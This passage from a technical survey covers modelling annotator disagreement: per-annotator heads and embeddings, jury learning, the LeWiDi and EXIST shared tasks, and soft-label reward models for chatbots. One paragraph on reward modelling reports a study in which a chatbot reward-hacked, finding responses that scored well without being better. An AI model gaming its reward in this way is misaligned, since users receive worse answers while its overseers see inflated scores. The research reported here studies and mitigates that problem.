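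On GoEmotions, with 82 annotators and six emotions, the per-annotator heads beat majority-label training on only two emotions. Some annotators had never marked an emotion that their head had to predict. With the 29 annotators who had fewer than 1,000 training labels removed, the heads did better on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Better prediction of the majority label is therefore a weak reason to use heads. A stronger reason is that their predictions vary more on posts that annotators disagree about.

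With thousands of annotators, a separate head for each takes a lot of computation, and most heads get little training data. *Dealing with Disagreements* proposed grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one head. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) implemented this and reports that it beat both majority-label training and modelling each annotator separately, while using less computation than separate modelling.

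### Describing annotators with numbers

A cheaper option is to give every annotator a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and to train one network that takes both the text and the embedding as input. If hᵢ describes text i and eⱼ describes annotator j, the prediction is

p(y | hᵢ, eⱼ) = softmax(φ(hᵢ, eⱼ))

Here φ is a learned function shared by all annotators. Each new annotator adds only a few dozen numbers, and annotators with similar habits end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use one annotator's labels to improve its predictions for another. Xu and Jurgens conclude that embeddings therefore suit datasets with thousands of annotators who each labelled a few items.

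The simplest φ adds one number per annotator to the score for "toxic", higher for stricter people. If the model gives a comment a 70% chance of being called toxic before this adjustment, the chance becomes 86% for an annotator with an adjustment of +1 and 34% for one with −1.5. This captures general strictness but not opinions about particular topics. To capture those, φ has to combine the annotator's numbers with the text's features.

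*AnnoBERT* (2022), a hate speech model, compares two kinds of annotator embedding. One starts at random and changes during training, and the other is made from the person's labelling history. The raw history records each training text as 1 for "hate", −1 for "not hate" and 0 if the person didn't label it. On datasets with many annotators, *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) reports accuracy up to 17% higher with embeddings than with the text alone. Writing the annotator's ID next to the text made the model worse.

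### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicts individual annotators' votes so that a platform can decide whose votes count. The data contain 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most of the 17,280 annotators rated about 20 comments. The model combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator, and the annotator's groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation. The group embeddings help predict the votes of people with few labels, and the annotator embedding captures how a person differs from their groups.

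The user then describes a jury, for example six men and six women. The system draws twelve annotators who fit that description, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve. It repeats this with many other juries of the same composition and returns the median of the averages. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose the predicted ratings for a comment average 0.8 among men and 1.3 among women. A jury of six men and six women gives an average of 1.05, so the comment counts as toxic. With eight men and four women, the average is 0.97 and it doesn't. The system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse the decision, which here is replacing two women with men.

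The full model predicted one person's rating with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version of the model given only the annotator's groups. Most of the improvement therefore came from using information about the individual. The standard classifier's error was also much higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the full model's errors for the two groups were almost equal (0.65 and 0.62).

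Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original annotator pool, which was 74% White, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, most often on comments that had divided the annotators. Some of those reversals may come from differences between the jury model and the standard classifier rather than from the moderators' choices. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original pool, using the same model for both, would isolate the effect of those choices.

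### Asking the group a comment targets

Choosing a jury for every comment would be slow, and the person choosing may not recognise whom a comment insults. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) presents a system that automates this choice. One language model predicts which groups a comment could harm. Another predicts an annotator's rating from the comment and a description of the annotator. The system uses the ratings predicted for annotators in the targeted group. Fleisig and colleagues argue that these people's judgment deserves particular attention because they would suffer the harm and usually know more about it.

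They used the same comments as Gordon and colleagues. Their model predicted the average rating of annotators in the targeted group with an error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that read only the text. It was less reliable at identifying which groups a comment targeted. On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, its list of groups was exactly right for 58 and at least partly right for 81.

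They also tested which facts about an annotator help to predict that person's ratings:

| Information added to the comment | Average error for one person's rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| An ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers about online experiences | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

The ID made predictions worse here, while the annotator's embedding was the most useful input in jury learning. Both results make sense if an arbitrary code carries no useful information when a language model reads it as text, but can be used to look up an embedding learned for that person. *You Are What You Annotate* found the same contrast.

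Fleisig and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid tracking individuals, but fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator. The full description therefore identifies a person almost as well as an ID does, and the model may have learned some people's habits from it. A version given only three facts (race, social media use, and whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem) is more private, and its error of 0.79 matched that of the model given all the demographics. The results for single facts look unstable. Models given only gender or only education had errors of 1.0, worse than the model given no information about the annotator.

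### Language models that imitate an annotator

A general language model can imitate an annotator from examples of their past answers, without any special architecture. The examples can include the annotator's written explanations for their labels.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) first tested whether annotators can be identified from their explanations. They used the VariErr inference data and a set of paraphrase judgments on a scale from −5 to 5, each with four annotators. Given one VariErr label and its explanation, a classifier picked the right annotator 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. Averaging over 50 answers by the same person raised its accuracy to 96%. A single explanation depends mostly on the sentences it discusses, and the writer's habits become clear only over many items.

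They then compared ways of making a language model answer as a particular person would. The table shows how often Qwen3, a model with 4 billion parameters, gave the same label or score as the annotator.

| What the model received | Inference labels | Paraphrase scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator except a code | 47.2% | 29.2% |
| A written profile based on 50 past answers | 49.2% | 27.8% |
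| The 50 past answers | 53.5% | 40.7% |
| Profile and past answers | 54.5% | 41.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the annotator's past answers | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 62.7% | 45.5% |

The profile helped little, and fine-tuning helped most. Part of the gain from fine-tuning must come from learning the task, since a model trained on hundreds of labelled pairs also learns more about how people in general use the labels. Preference training teaches the model to prefer the target annotator's answer to another annotator's answer with the same or nearly the same label, so it mostly teaches how that annotator explains their labels. That is probably why it barely changed how often the model's labels matched the annotator's.

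Another language model judged whether the imitations were recognisable by comparing each answer with those of the four annotators and picking the most similar. For imitations produced after both kinds of training, the judge picked the intended annotator 56% of the time on paraphrases but only 33% on inference, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Much larger models followed examples in the prompt considerably better, but they weren't consistently better at imitating a particular annotator.

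Examples of an annotator's past labels can be enough for a model to copy a simple habit. One contest entry, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), reproduced one annotator's preference for the label 0 and never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. Descriptions of a person are a weaker basis for prediction. Xu and Jurgens note that models answering as a described persona are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and can amplify stereotypes, and that persona traits explain only a small part of the variation in people's answers.

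### Whose answers are hardest to predict

These methods are meant to represent minority views, so their accuracy for people who often disagree with others matters more than their average accuracy. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms included output heads, methods from recommender systems, and simple averages for comparison. Within each dataset, the researchers looked at how the error for each annotator varied with how often that person disagreed with others and how many items they had labelled.

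People who disagreed more were harder to predict. For each standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 times the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference.

Models may fail to learn coherent minority opinions, or some of the annotators who often disagree may be careless. Having annotators label some items twice would help to reveal carelessness. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. That advice suits a project that enforces a policy, but not one that surveys opinions.

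Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing labels, so their result about the number of labels doesn't mean that 20 labels are as good as 2,000. A model may predict a person with few labels fairly well by relying on what most people would say. In GoEmotions, by contrast, individual heads performed worse because they had too few examples.

### Separate predictions or soft labels

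Soft-label training predicts the human label distribution directly. Averaging accurate predictions for each annotator gives the same distribution if the annotators are a fair sample of the population. Annotator-specific models have an advantage when different people label different items. Suppose two similar conversations each have a 70% chance of being unsafe. If four strict annotators and one lenient annotator label the first, and one strict and four lenient annotators label the second, the expected shares of "unsafe" votes are 68% and 44%. A soft-label model has to treat this difference as random noise, while an annotator-specific model can attribute it to who labelled each conversation.

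*Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024) compared the two approaches on two datasets. One had 7,000 training tweets, each labelled by five anonymous annotators from a pool of 20. The other, ConvAbuse, had 2,501 training conversations and eight annotators whose identities were known. The table shows cross-entropy against the annotators' label shares, so lower is better.

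| Method | Tweets, anonymous annotators | Conversations, identified annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on soft labels | 0.764 | 0.983 |
| A separate BERT model per set of labels | 0.972 | 0.678 |
| A separate Llama 2 model per set of labels | 1.245 | 0.620 |

Soft labels did better than separate models when the annotators weren't identified, and each separate model had to learn from a mixture of different people's answers. With identified annotators, separate models did clearly better. But the datasets also differ in size, and Xu and colleagues think the soft-label model overfitted the smaller one, so the comparison can't show how much knowing who gave each label helps by itself. The separate models' predictions are shares of a few votes and often include zeros, so their cross-entropy is unreliable.

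The methods have different requirements:

| Method | Labels it needs | Predictions for someone new | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Vote counts | Only the population's answers | Almost none |
| One head per annotator | Identifiers and, ideally, 1,000 or more labels each | None | About 9% more training time with 18 annotators |
| Embeddings | Identifiers, and as few as 20 labels each | Only from group or survey information | A short list of numbers per person |
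| Language model with past answers | Dozens of answers per person, preferably with explanations | Yes, after collecting some answers | A long prompt, or a separately tuned copy of some weights |

None of the experiments with embeddings or survey answers shows that these methods work for annotators who are absent from the training data. Gordon and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues held out comments rather than annotators, so most annotators in their test data had probably also rated training comments. A platform that wants to predict its own users' reactions would first have to hold out all the ratings from some annotators and measure the error on them.

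Annotator-specific models are worth the extra work when each person has labelled many items and the project either needs predictions for particular groups or expects to change whose views count. Otherwise, soft labels are the simpler choice.

### Who chooses the jury

A soft-label model also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data. Gordon and colleagues argue that choosing jurors openly is better than inheriting them, and that a platform should publish the composition of its jury and let outsiders try different ones. An activist whose post was removed could then see whether people with other political views would have kept it.

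Open choice can also make things worse. A platform could leave out a group that it finds inconvenient or, by accident or on purpose, fill seats with racist jurors, and the model would then make racist decisions. The platform could also blame the jury for decisions that it is responsible for itself. *Dealing with Disagreements* warns that if engineers keep only the heads that best predict the majority label, they remove the people who disagree with it. Xu and colleagues did something similar with the tweets when they based the final prediction on the three most accurate of the separate models.

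Letting the targeted group decide avoids some of this discretion, but it doesn't settle every case, because members of a group disagree with one another and some comments set two groups against each other. The jurors are also simulated. The people they represent haven't read or discussed the comment, and a prediction based on 20 of their old ratings can be wrong. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend using predictions to find comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, and then asking real members of that group.

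## The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks

Most studies of soft labels and annotator-specific models use their own datasets and scores, so their results are hard to compare. A shared task is a research competition in which every team uses the same datasets and is scored the same way. The organisers release labelled training data and later test items without labels, then score the teams' predictions and publish a ranking. Many teams then write a paper about their system. Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of shared tasks, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, for models that learn from annotators' separate votes.

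### 2021: one team enters

The first edition was part of SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, describe its five datasets:

| Task | Items | Annotators | Average labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of words in tweets | 14,000 | 177 | 16.4 |
| Whether a phrase mentions something new | 96,305 | 1,741 | 11.9 |
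| Which of two short texts is funnier | 18,002 | 272 | 5.0 |
| Type of scene in a photograph | 10,000 | 59 | 2.5 |
| Object in a photograph (CIFAR-10H) | 10,000 | 2,457 | 51.1 |

The organisers scored the top label with F1 and the predicted distribution with cross-entropy. They supplied a working model for every task so teams could concentrate on how to learn from the votes. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one, called UOR, submitted final predictions. Two others said they hadn't come up with a new method.

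The organisers' own experiment is therefore the most useful result. On four of the tasks they trained the same model on majority labels and on soft labels:

| Task | F1, majority | F1, soft | Cross-entropy, majority | Cross-entropy, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.753 | 0.767 | 2.263 | 1.084 |
| New mentions | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.397 | 0.273 |
| Scenes | 0.806 | 0.833 | 2.833 | 1.691 |
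| CIFAR-10H | 0.646 | 0.698 | 2.610 | 1.052 |

Training on soft labels gave better results in every comparison. The cross-entropy gaps may be somewhat inflated, because the organisers didn't always score against plain vote shares. For the part-of-speech and scene tasks, they computed the reference with the exponential formula described earlier, which favours models trained on targets from the same formula.

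UOR beat both versions on CIFAR-10H, with an F1 of 0.769 and a cross-entropy of 0.827, although it trained on majority labels. It used a training method that looks for flat solutions and a stronger network, which made up for the worse training target on this dataset.

### 2023: offensive and sexist text

Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, suspected that the strong starting models, or the need to know both text and images, had put teams off. They replaced the starting models with a trivial baseline and chose four text datasets, all with yes-or-no labels on subjective questions:

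| Dataset | Items | Labels per item | Annotators | Unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit: hate speech in tweets | 1,120 | 6 | 6 | 69% |
| ArMIS: sexism in Arabic tweets | 943 | 3 | 3 | 65% |
| ConvAbuse: abuse of AI chat systems | 4,050 | 3 or more | 8 | 86% |
| MD-Agreement: offensive tweets | 10,753 | 5 | over 800 | 42% |

For two of the datasets, the organisers knew the annotators' backgrounds. A conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman labelled ArMIS. Three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled HS-Brexit. Whenever these two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the others didn't.

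This time more than 130 groups registered, 30 submitted predictions and 13 wrote papers. The ranking used cross-entropy, and F1 was extra information. Nearly every team beat the baseline, which gave 100% to each dataset's more common label. This means little, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes such certainty. Predicting 50/50 for every item scores 0.693 on any yes-or-no dataset, and eight teams did worse than that on HS-Brexit and five on ArMIS.

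Leonardelli and colleagues warn against comparing cross-entropy across datasets. The best scores on ArMIS (0.469) and MD-Agreement (0.472) are nearly equal, but the average entropy of the annotators' votes differs. It is about 0.22 on ArMIS, where 35% of tweets split two to one, and about 0.34 on MD-Agreement, where nearly 30% split three to two and a similar share four to one. If the test items resemble the rest, subtracting this entropy from the best scores gives a KL divergence of about 0.25 on ArMIS and 0.13 on MD-Agreement.

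The top two teams both trained on soft labels, but so did some of the lowest-ranked ones. The seven best teams wrote no papers, so it isn't clear why they did better. Teams differed in their networks, data and tuning as well as their training targets, so a ranking can't separate these effects the way the 2021 experiment did.

The organisers also used predictions from 14 of the best submissions to check how F1 depends on annotator agreement. On the most evenly divided items, the systems' top label was wrong 46% of the time, hardly better than chance. Some of those errors were unavoidable because the organisers had picked the "correct" label at random when the vote was tied.

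### 2025: the split and the individual votes

The 2025 edition moved to NLPerspectives, a workshop on modelling different points of view. Systems had to predict the distribution of labels on each item in Task A and each annotator's label in Task B. In one sarcasm item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. The correct answer for Task A is 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3. For Task B, a system has to predict the rating each of the four people gave.

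| Dataset | Items | Labels | Labels per item | Annotators | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC: sarcasm in replies | 7,036 | 31,984 | 4–6 | 872 | 1 to 6 |
| MP: irony on Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages | 18,778 | 94,342 | 2–21 | 506 | yes or no |
| Par: whether two questions mean the same | 500 | 2,000 | 4 | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| VEN: natural language inference | 500 | 1,933 | 1–6 | 4 | one or more of three labels |

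VEN is the first round of VariErr, and the annotators of Par explained their labels too.

Because of the criticism of cross-entropy, the organisers scored Task A with Manhattan distance on MP and VEN and Wasserstein distance on the two rating scales. Task B used the error rate on MP and VEN, and on the scales the average distance from the person's rating as a fraction of the scale's range. Lower is better throughout. A team's final position depended on its average rank over the four datasets, and systems without a statistically significant difference shared a rank. Fifteen teams took part and nine papers came out of it. These are the Task A scores that Leonardelli reports for the top three teams and the baselines:

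| Task A | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (1st) | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa (2nd) | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter (3rd) | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

The same teams led Task B:

| Task B | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (1st) | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
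| DeMeVa (2nd) | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter (3rd) | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

On sarcasm in Task B, Opt-ICL's guesses were off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for always guessing the most common rating. Irony was much harder to predict. Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the same answer. No other team did significantly better than the constant answer.

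The Task A scores on irony look poor partly because most items have only about five votes, which makes the noise floor high.

### Putting past answers in the prompt

The two leading teams both showed a language model how a particular person had answered before and asked it to continue. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, built the winning system from Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, in three steps:

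1. They trained the model on more than 40 other datasets that contain human variation or uncertainty, so that it would learn to pick up patterns from examples in a prompt.
2. They fine-tuned a copy on each competition dataset. Every training text held the answers of a single annotator.
3. To predict a new answer, they wrote a prompt with the task, the annotator's demographics, and as many of that person's past answers as fit into 3,000 tokens (word pieces). That came to about 16 answers on MP and 29 to 35 on the other datasets. The item to be judged came last.

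They then took the model's probability for each possible answer. For Task B on the rating scales, they submitted the median because it minimises the expected distance from the person's answer. Suppose the model gives a person a 30% chance of answering 1, 25% of answering 2 and 45% of answering 5. The most likely answer is 5, but guessing 5 would be off by 1.95 points on average, while guessing the median, 2, would be off by 1.65.

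For Task A they averaged the predictions for the people who had labelled the item. On CSC and VEN they mixed this average half and half with the share of those people for whom each label was the top prediction. This made the distribution sharper, and they used it because it scored better on held-out items. The result fits the earlier finding that distances such as Manhattan can favour overconfident predictions when panels are small.

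*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* describes a simpler method that needs no training. The team gave a ready-made model ten of the annotator's past answers, chosen in one of two ways. The first picked the items most similar to the new one. The second, stratified sampling, kept the proportions of the annotator's labels, so someone who had answered 1 half the time would have about five 1s among the ten examples. With GPT-4o, stratified sampling improved the Task A score on CSC from 0.840 to 0.792 but made almost no difference on MP (0.466 and 0.469). The choice of model mattered more. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 did worse on MP than the most frequent distribution, and the team thinks these models handled some of the nine languages poorly.

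Adding the annotators' explanations to the stratified examples improved GPT-4o's Task A score on VEN from 0.44 to 0.38 but worsened Llama's from 0.36 to 0.44. VEN has only 50 test items, so neither change is strong evidence.

The models often predicted that everyone would agree on items that look simple. In one, a post recalls when half an anna, an old Indian coin, was worth something, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic.

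### What the winning system needed

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system one at a time. These are the Task B scores:

| Version of Opt-ICL | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| One past answer | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No fine-tuning on the competition data | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
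| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Neither kind of training | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

Cutting the past answers in the prompt to one made the predictions worse on all four datasets. Removing the demographics made a significant difference only on MP, and that difference was small. On Par the prompt also included the annotator's ID, which had appeared in the training data, but the ID didn't make up for the missing answers. The model made much better use of answers in the prompt than of answers from fine-tuning.

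The fine-tuning also mattered on the two large datasets, where skipping it hurt performance slightly more than removing the past answers did. On Par and VEN, which have about 400 training items each, fine-tuning made no significant difference.

Demographics did help some smaller models. The McMaster team, which came fourth in both tasks, found that adding them improved RoBERTa, with nationality and ethnicity helping most.

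### Where smaller models won

The third-placed team, twinhter, fine-tuned BERT on pairs of a text and an annotator, with background information about the annotator where available. Its Task B scores on Par and VEN were clearly better than those of the language models. Only four people labelled these datasets, and each gave about 350 to 400 training labels, compared with 29 on CSC and 120 on MP. Fine-tuning could use all of these labels, while Opt-ICL's prompt had room for about 30.

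The explanations make this lead harder to interpret. Leonardelli reports that all three leading systems used them on Par and VEN. An explanation written for a test item would usually reveal its label, and it is unclear from the published task description whether teams could read the explanations for test items.

All three top teams made their Task A distributions by combining predictions of individual answers. Leonardelli takes this as a sign that understanding annotators improves predictions overall. But the systems that averaged over an item's own annotators were also given the identities of those annotators, which a platform predicting the public's reaction wouldn't have. Two teams that ignored annotators also tied for first place on one dataset each. PromotionGo tied on MP (0.428) by training several models directly on Manhattan distance with extra translated data. Uncertain Mis(Takes)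 tied on VEN (0.308) by having a language model write 128 explanations per item and measuring how much they differed in meaning.

The results don't show that any of these systems works for new annotators, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. Opt-ICL could in principle adapt to a new annotator from a few of their answers in the prompt, but nobody tested this. It was also slow, taking 23.5 hours on one graphics processor to predict the 18,693 test labels of MP, although Sorensen and Choi hadn't tried to speed it up. All four datasets were text. The baselines ignored the item, so the results don't show how the entries compare with a calibrated model trained on majority votes.

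### Sexism in memes and videos

As of spring 2026, there was no sign of a fourth edition. The LeWiDi website listed only three, and the programme of the 2026 NLPerspectives workshop had no shared task. EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism, uses the same approach. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which covered tweets, memes and TikTok videos. The 2026 edition used only memes and videos, 8,294 in all, in English and Spanish.

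In EXIST, teams decide whether each item is sexist, whether its author means to be sexist or to condemn sexism, and which of five kinds of sexism it contains, such as stereotyping or objectification. Teams can submit single labels or probabilities, and the organisers score the probabilities against the share of annotators who chose each label. The official score penalises labelling a sexist item as not sexist more than confusing two kinds of sexism.

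Six people labelled each meme in the training set, and they often disagreed. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.282 for whether a meme is sexist, and lower values for the finer questions. The single-label ranking includes only memes on which more than three of the six agreed, so memes with a three-to-three split count only in the ranking for probabilities.

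The 2026 data also include eye movements, heart rate and brain activity, recorded from 16 people as they looked at the material. The organisers hope these signals will capture reactions that people don't report.

In 2026, 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions, 523 of them as probabilities. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, ranked first on probability predictions for the kinds of sexism in memes and fourth on the other two questions. They used a ready-made Google model to turn each meme into a list of numbers and trained only a small network on its output, minimizing the KL divergence from the shares of annotators who chose each label.

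Their network predicts the answers in stages. Suppose four of six annotators call a meme sexist, and three of those four think the author means it. The network learns to predict 67% for "sexist" and 75% for "means it, if sexist". Multiplying the two gives 50% for a sexist meme whose author means it, which leaves 17% for a meme that condemns sexism and 33% for one that isn't sexist. The three probabilities always add up to one, and neither kind of sexism can get a higher probability than "sexist" itself.

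## Training reward models on split preferences

Developers can't write down a rule for what makes a chatbot's answer good, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Annotators read a prompt with two responses, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model learns from these choices to score any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher. Any certainty the reward model learns from majority votes therefore carries over into the chatbot's responses.

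### How often people disagree about responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, saying whether one response was clearly better, slightly better or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Annotators favoured opposite responses, with at least one of them having a clear preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

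Much of the disagreement was a matter of taste. In the examples that the researchers sorted by hand, the most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two responses discussed whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. Mistakes, such as false claims, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

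### The Bradley–Terry loss with a soft label

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap d between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r_A − r_B

If a share p of the annotators chose A, the soft-label loss is the cross-entropy

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

Its slope is σ(d) − p, the prediction minus the target, as in a classifier. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at

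d = ln(p / (1 − p))

If three of five people prefer response A to response B, the reward gap d that minimizes the loss is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If four do, it is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. A majority label sets p, the target probability that A is preferred, to 1 in both cases. The slope of the loss is then σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every gap, so training keeps widening the gap unless other pairs, the model's limits or early stopping stop it. A unanimous soft label also sets p to 1, but adding one imaginary vote for each response limits the best gap for five votes to ln 6 = 1.792.

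Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two targets in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using MultiPref, HelpSteer2, its successor HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM, whose "votes" come from ten reward models instead of people. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs that each have one accepted winner. The Brier score here uses only the probability a model gives the winner, so a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

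| Training data | Model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
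| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

Soft labels did better on HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. On MultiPref, which labels do better depends on the size of the model, and the smallest soft-label model picked the winner less than half the time. RewardBench also can't measure the main expected benefit of soft labels, a closer match to divided opinion, because each of its pairs has a single winner. Fang and colleagues also dropped every evenly split pair from the training data. Soft labels can use these pairs by setting the best reward gap to zero, while a majority vote gives them no label.

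The two targets differed more clearly in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small chatbot, then graded its responses with a stronger reward model. With the majority-trained reward model, the grades soon fell. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the chatbot finds responses that score well without being better. The grades didn't fall as quickly with the soft-label model. This is one set of experiments on one dataset, graded by a reward model instead of people, but the results fit the idea that unlimited reward gaps give the chatbot more to exploit.

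The opposite approach treats a split vote as a sign of bad data. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability with Dawid and Skene's method and infer one winner per pair. They then train the chatbot directly on these winners, giving less weight to pairs that divided the reliable annotators. The weight never falls below one half, so a three-to-two pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. A lower weight makes the gap widen more slowly but, unlike a soft label, doesn't give it a stopping point. Like the reliability adjustment for the vaccine tweets, the method also treats people with minority tastes as less reliable. That is reasonable when annotators disagree about whether a response contains an error, but not when they disagree about whether 53 words are enough.

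### One score for two situations

A reward gap near zero can mean that two responses are equally good or that people are divided. Suppose annotators compare two short answers about the necklace that differ by one word, and the vote splits evenly. They then compare one of the short answers with the 356-word one, and the vote splits evenly again. Soft-label training sets both gaps to zero. Either choice is fine in the first comparison, but in the second, half the readers will be dissatisfied whichever response the chatbot gives.

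Zhang and colleagues used ROC AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses distinguishes pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Six reward models that give each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49 on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including models trained on every annotator's vote. One reason may be that annotators often agreed that the pairs with the smallest gaps were tied. A model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores gave an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when some clearly preferred one response and some the other.

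Single scores can also get the order of responses wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that if annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses.

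For example, three of five people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table shows the best fit that a Bradley–Terry model can reach with exact soft labels:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first response | Prediction of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Most people prefer A to B, but the model scores B higher because B has a Borda count of 0.7 and A has 0.6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda rule, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. One could defend the result here, since nobody ranks B last. But the rule also rewards dishonest voting. If the three people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

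Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, mostly high-income students use a chatbot for advice on college admissions. Suppose information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, is worth 10 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of students prefer responses without the information, so the reward model scores responses that include it lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. A project that needs the average benefit has to ask people how much better one response is than another.

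### Predicting a range of scores

To separate "equally good" from "divided", Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for a bell curve of people's opinions. The probability that a random person prefers A is then

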